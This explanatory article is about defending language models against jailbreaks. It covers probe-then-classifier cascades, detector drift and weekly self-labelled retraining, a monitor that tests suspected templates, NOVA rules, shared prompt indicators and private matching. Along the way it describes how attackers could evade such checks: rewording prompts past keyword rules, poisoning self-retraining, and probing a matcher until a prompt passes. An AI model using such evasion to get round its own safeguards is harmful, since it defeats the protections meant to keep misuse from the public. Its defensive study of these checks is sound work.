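An operator can send matches to a slower, more accurate check instead of blocking them all. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic, aimed at requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal signals, monitors every exchange. When the probe's score is high, a language model trained as a classifier examines the user's prompt and the model's answer together, and the system combines its score with the probe's.

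Anthropic ran the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, but the complete system flagged only 0.05% for refusal. Blocking everything the probe escalated would have made the service unusable for many people.

A similarity matcher could also escalate its matches to a second check. Suppose that check confirms 95% of the attacks it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless prompts. In the example of a million prompts, the service would then block 874 attacks and about 500 harmless prompts, so 64% of its blocks would be right instead of 8%. The overall detection rate would fall from 92% to 87%, because the service would block an attack only if both checks flagged it. The second check might do worse in practice, since the harmless prompts it receives are the ones that look most like attacks.

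The cost of such a system depends on how much traffic it escalates:

average cost = cost of the first check + share escalated × cost of the second check

In an earlier version of Anthropic's system, the first check was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second check uses 1 unit of compute, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of it from the first check. A probe adds almost no compute because it reuses numbers that the main model already computes. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, the average falls to about 0.055 units, which is consistent with the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

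The table compares the four tested systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight harmful test questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One check of prompt and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
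| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system adds by far the least computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the protected model, compared with 23.7% for the version published in 2025. The last system also has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but one discovery in 198,000 attempts is too few to show that it is more secure than the two systems above it.

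A similarity matcher needs little enough compute to serve as a first check. Comparing one embedding with 13,811 stored ones takes about 28 million arithmetic operations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, so the comparison takes about as much compute as probing 75 tokens. Computing the embedding takes more, because a separate model has to process the prompt, but a text fingerprint can be computed without a model.

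However, a matcher should not be the only first check, because the second check never receives the attacks that the first one misses. Anthropic's team set the threshold of its small language model so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal tests. A matcher that misses most paraphrases can't catch that many attacks at any reasonable threshold. It could still run beside a probe, with the prompt going to the second check if either one flags it.

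### Attacks change over time

A detector that works well when installed may get worse as new attacks appear. Piet and colleagues trained a small language model on prompts from one month of 2023 and tested it on prompts from the following nine months. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% by the end.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week without new human labels. The detector labelled each week's prompts itself, and these labels went into the training data for the next version. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed attacks from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining with correct labels for every prompt did no better.

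This worked because attacks changed slowly enough for the detector to label most new ones correctly. It worked less well when Piet and colleagues started with one week of labelled data instead of a month. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the detector then caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 95.6% with monthly retraining. With retraining every two months it caught 95.5%, the same as with no retraining.

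Using only some of the new data also caused problems. When they retrained the detector on only the half of the new prompts it was least sure about, detection at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the 98.0% of a detector they never retrained. The detector is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is unsure about, so a training set made up of them contains more errors.

A matcher can keep up in a similar way by adding each attack it catches to its reference set, which takes seconds instead of a week. Speed matters because players in Tensor Trust did most of their copying on the first day. The risk is also similar, because a matcher that stores a harmless prompt by mistake will start flagging others like it. It would be safer to add only matches that a second check has confirmed.

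### What the ten-month test measures

Piet and colleagues simulated 3,000 of the roughly 3,900 jailbreaks in their benchmark, drawing ten for each day from the 76 templates on the JailbreakChat website. About half the draws favoured templates with many votes, as a newcomer might, and half favoured templates whose votes were rising fastest, as an experienced user might. They then paired each jailbreak with its own harmful request.

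Each template therefore appears about 39 times on average, with the same wording and different payloads. The benchmark mainly tests whether a detector recognises a template when its payload changes and keeps working when new templates become popular. A text fingerprint that measures containment should also do well on those 3,000 jailbreaks once each template is in the reference set, although Piet and colleagues didn't test one. The other 900 or so came mostly from forums and prompt-sharing sites and are probably more varied.

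The benchmark gives little evidence of how well a detector would handle deliberate rewording, because Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. An attacker who did adapt could exploit the weekly retraining. If the detector labelled a reworded template as harmless, the next version would be trained on that label and might become even less likely to flag similar prompts.

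### Testing a suspected template

Retraining a detector on its own labels also fails when an attack is very different from earlier ones. Piet and colleagues tested their retrained detector on prompts from AutoDAN and GCG, another program that generates jailbreaks automatically. Of the prompts that drew harmful answers, it caught 10% of AutoDAN's and 14% of GCG's.

Their separate monitor caught 51% and 79%, because it tests what a template does instead of how it is worded. It works in four steps:

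1. A moderation filter checks the main model's answer. The monitor continues only if the answer looks harmful.
2. GPT-4o-mini separates the template from the payload. It returns a copy of the prompt with a gap where the request was, and the request by itself, so that the monitor can recover the template even if one of the two is wrong.
3. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests into the gap, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the results to Mistral-7B.
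4. It counts the kinds of harm in the ten answers. If there are at least five, it classifies the template as a jailbreak.

Counting kinds of harm rather than harmful answers avoids the common mistake of classifying a single-purpose prompt as a reusable template. A long prompt written for one purpose may lead the model to ignore the new request and answer the original one ten times. Those ten harmful answers would contain only one kind of harm.

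The monitor has its own weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini had trouble finding the template when part of the prompt was nonsense, which is common in GCG attacks. The monitor also flagged some harmful requests that contained no jailbreak, because Mistral sometimes answers those anyway.

The monitor needs ten extra answers from a language model for each suspected template, and it can't start until the main model has answered. This makes it better at finding new attacks than at blocking them. It also produces a template with the payload removed, which a matcher needs to measure containment. An operator could use the monitor to find a new template once and the matcher to recognise later copies with little computation.

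Piet and colleagues added the monitor's labels to those of the retrained detector. Detection rose from 99.8% to 99.9%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. The gain was small because the detector already missed very little on this data. The gain could be larger for a service that receives many new kinds of attack.

### Rules that combine several checks

An analyst who finds a new attack can write a rule for it by hand with *NOVA*, an open-source tool by the security researcher Thomas Roccia (fr0gger). One rule can combine keywords, similarity to a phrase, and a question for a language model. The format resembles that of YARA rules for malware. The table shows what a rule for the Marta template could contain.

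| Part of the rule | Example | Variants it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | "stay in character" | Payload swap |
| Similarity | "a ship's cook answers a sailor's question", with a threshold of 0.6 | Payload swap, edited copy and perhaps the paraphrase |
| Question for a language model | "Does the prompt have an invented character answer the question?" | All four, including the radio play |

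The analyst also decides how to combine the parts, which has a large effect on errors. Suppose the similarity check catches 90% of attacks, the language model catches 80%, each has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and their mistakes are independent. Flagging a prompt when either one matches would catch 98% of attacks and flag about 2% of harmless prompts. Requiring both to match would catch 72% of attacks and flag 0.01% of harmless prompts.

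If 1,000 of a million prompts were attacks, 5% of the looser rule's alerts would be for actual attacks, compared with 88% of the stricter rule's. The real difference would be smaller, because a harmless role-play that triggers one check may well trigger the other.

dogesec argues that NOVA rules still work when an attacker rewrites a prompt, because they also use similarity and a language model. That is only true of some rules. The main example in dogesec's article detects requests for a program that runs commands received over a network. It requires the word "socket" and a match from either the similarity check or the language model, so an attacker can avoid it by describing a socket without naming it.

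The similarity threshold in that rule is 0.2, which may be too low to exclude much. With some embedding models, the average similarity between random pairs of texts is well above 0.2, so nearly every prompt would pass the similarity check and the result would depend almost entirely on the keywords.

NOVA is still in beta, and fr0gger's project page lists no detection or false-alarm rates. An operator would need to test each rule on its own traffic before letting it block anything.

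### Sharing known attacks

Security teams already share indicators of compromise, such as the addresses and file hashes that an attacker has used. Roccia has proposed sharing similar indicators for prompts. The security company Anvilogic quotes the definition of an indicator of prompt compromise as "patterns or artifacts within prompts" that suggest someone is exploiting or misusing a model. Roccia's four categories are prompt manipulation (including jailbreaks), abuse of legitimate functions, suspicious patterns, and abnormal outputs.

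Roccia also runs PromptIntel, a catalogue of malicious prompts that others can contribute to. Filigran, which makes software for managing threat information, offers a connector that imports the catalogue. For each prompt, the connector stores the full text and creates an indicator that matches that exact text. If the catalogue has a NOVA rule for the prompt, the connector imports that too.

An exact match is even weaker than a keyword filter, since changing the payload defeats it. The full text is more useful, because the recipient can compute a fingerprint or embedding from it and choose a threshold for their own traffic.

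The quality of the entries also matters. The request for a network program in dogesec's example comes from PromptIntel, where it has no user ratings. The request has no jailbreak around it, so a matcher that stored it as a known attack might flag people who write legitimate remote-administration tools.

Some shared rules are based on guesses about what attackers wrote. In SecurityBreak's *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn’t See Coming!* (2025), Roccia complains that an Anthropic report on misuse of its Claude models didn't include the attackers' prompts. He used AI models to help guess them, and wrote NOVA rules to match the guesses. One guessed prompt asks for a job posting to be rewritten in professional, native-sounding English. Either a scammer or a recruiter whose first language isn't English might send that prompt.

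AI companies have reasons not to publish real prompts. A public list gives working jailbreaks to people who didn't have them and lets attackers check in advance whether a reworded version still matches.

### Matching against a secret list

Cryptography may offer a way to share a list without revealing it. *Half-Moon Cookie* (Zhang, Chakraborti and Reiter, 2026) describes a method for checking whether a file resembles anything on a company's list of malware, without the company seeing the file or the person checking it seeing the list.

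The sender's computer and the company's server first compute a similarity-preserving hash of the file together, using a technique called a garbled circuit that hides each side's data from the other. Computing the hash jointly also stops a dishonest sender from submitting the hash of a different file. A second private step then compares the hash z with the entries l in the list L, and blocks the file if

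d(z, l) ≤ T for at least one l in L

where d is the number of bits that differ and T is the threshold. If nothing matches, the server stores a token for the file. Anyone who receives the file can then confirm quickly, just before opening it, that it passed the check and that the company hasn't withdrawn its approval.

Private matching is much slower than ordinary matching, but Zhang and colleagues reduced both the time it takes and the data it sends. For an average email attachment of 194 kB, computing the hash in a single large garbled circuit would take 231 times as long as their method and send 43,505 times as much data.

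They tested the method on malware, not prompts, but it would suit SimHash codes because programs compare them by counting differing bits. An AI company checking its users' prompts against another company's list has no reason to submit a false hash, so it could use a simpler version in which it computes the hash itself and uses cryptography only for the comparison.

The quick second check would help less with chat, since a service usually processes each prompt only once. It would be more useful for files that many AI agents load, such as shared skills. Private matching also doesn't improve the hash, so a paraphrase that SimHash misses in an ordinary filter would still get through. Because the person checking learns whether the item matched, an attacker with access could keep rewording a prompt until it passed.

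### Where stored attacks fit at large providers

OpenAI, like Anthropic, now relies on several layers of checks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the Sol and Terra models have classifiers that read internal signals and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is producing it. Other systems scan certain conversations in real time and look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

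The security company NeuralTrust describes the real-time scan as a fast classifier that flags biology and cybersecurity topics, followed by a language model that assesses whether the content is safe. When the classifier that reads internal signals detects something suspicious, the system pauses the answer until a separate check determines whether to continue. Most users therefore see no delay from the pause.

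Running the slower check on all traffic would take a lot of computing power. In its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that applies a written safety policy to a text, OpenAI warns that this kind of reasoning can take a lot of time and computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

A template matcher is a useful addition to a topic classifier because it can recognise a known template even if the attacker has encoded the request to hide its subject. The classifier can still recognise a dangerous subject in a template that nobody has seen before. Adding the matcher is especially useful if a match only triggers the second check.

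These layers also cause false alarms. OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and acknowledges that they can hinder harmless users. Those users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. A system that uses a matcher could give role-players and researchers the same option, so that a wrong match would leave them with a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

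OpenAI tests its models extensively against known jailbreaks. When someone reports a jailbreak for GPT-5.6, staff reproduce it, develop a fix and test again. For the later model described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer worked. It also used a fixed set of attacks written by other AI models, with half of the attacks coming from an attacker whose prompts were not in the training data. These tests leave out the model's external classifiers, so they show whether training has made the model resistant to an attack, not whether a filter would recognise it.

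Similarity matching could limit the reuse of a newly discovered jailbreak until a lasting fix is ready. Adding one entry to a reference set would stop exact copies and light edits almost at once, while staff work on a defence that also covers paraphrases. Peng and colleagues' *Rapid Response* showed that one example of an attack can be enough to block many close variants.

Matching is also useful for investigation. Google searched the public web for known patterns of prompt injection to find out whether attackers were using it. After discovering a new template, a chatbot operator could search its logs in the same way to find earlier uses and the accounts behind them. The search could use a much looser threshold than a filter, because analysts would read the matches before anyone lost access.
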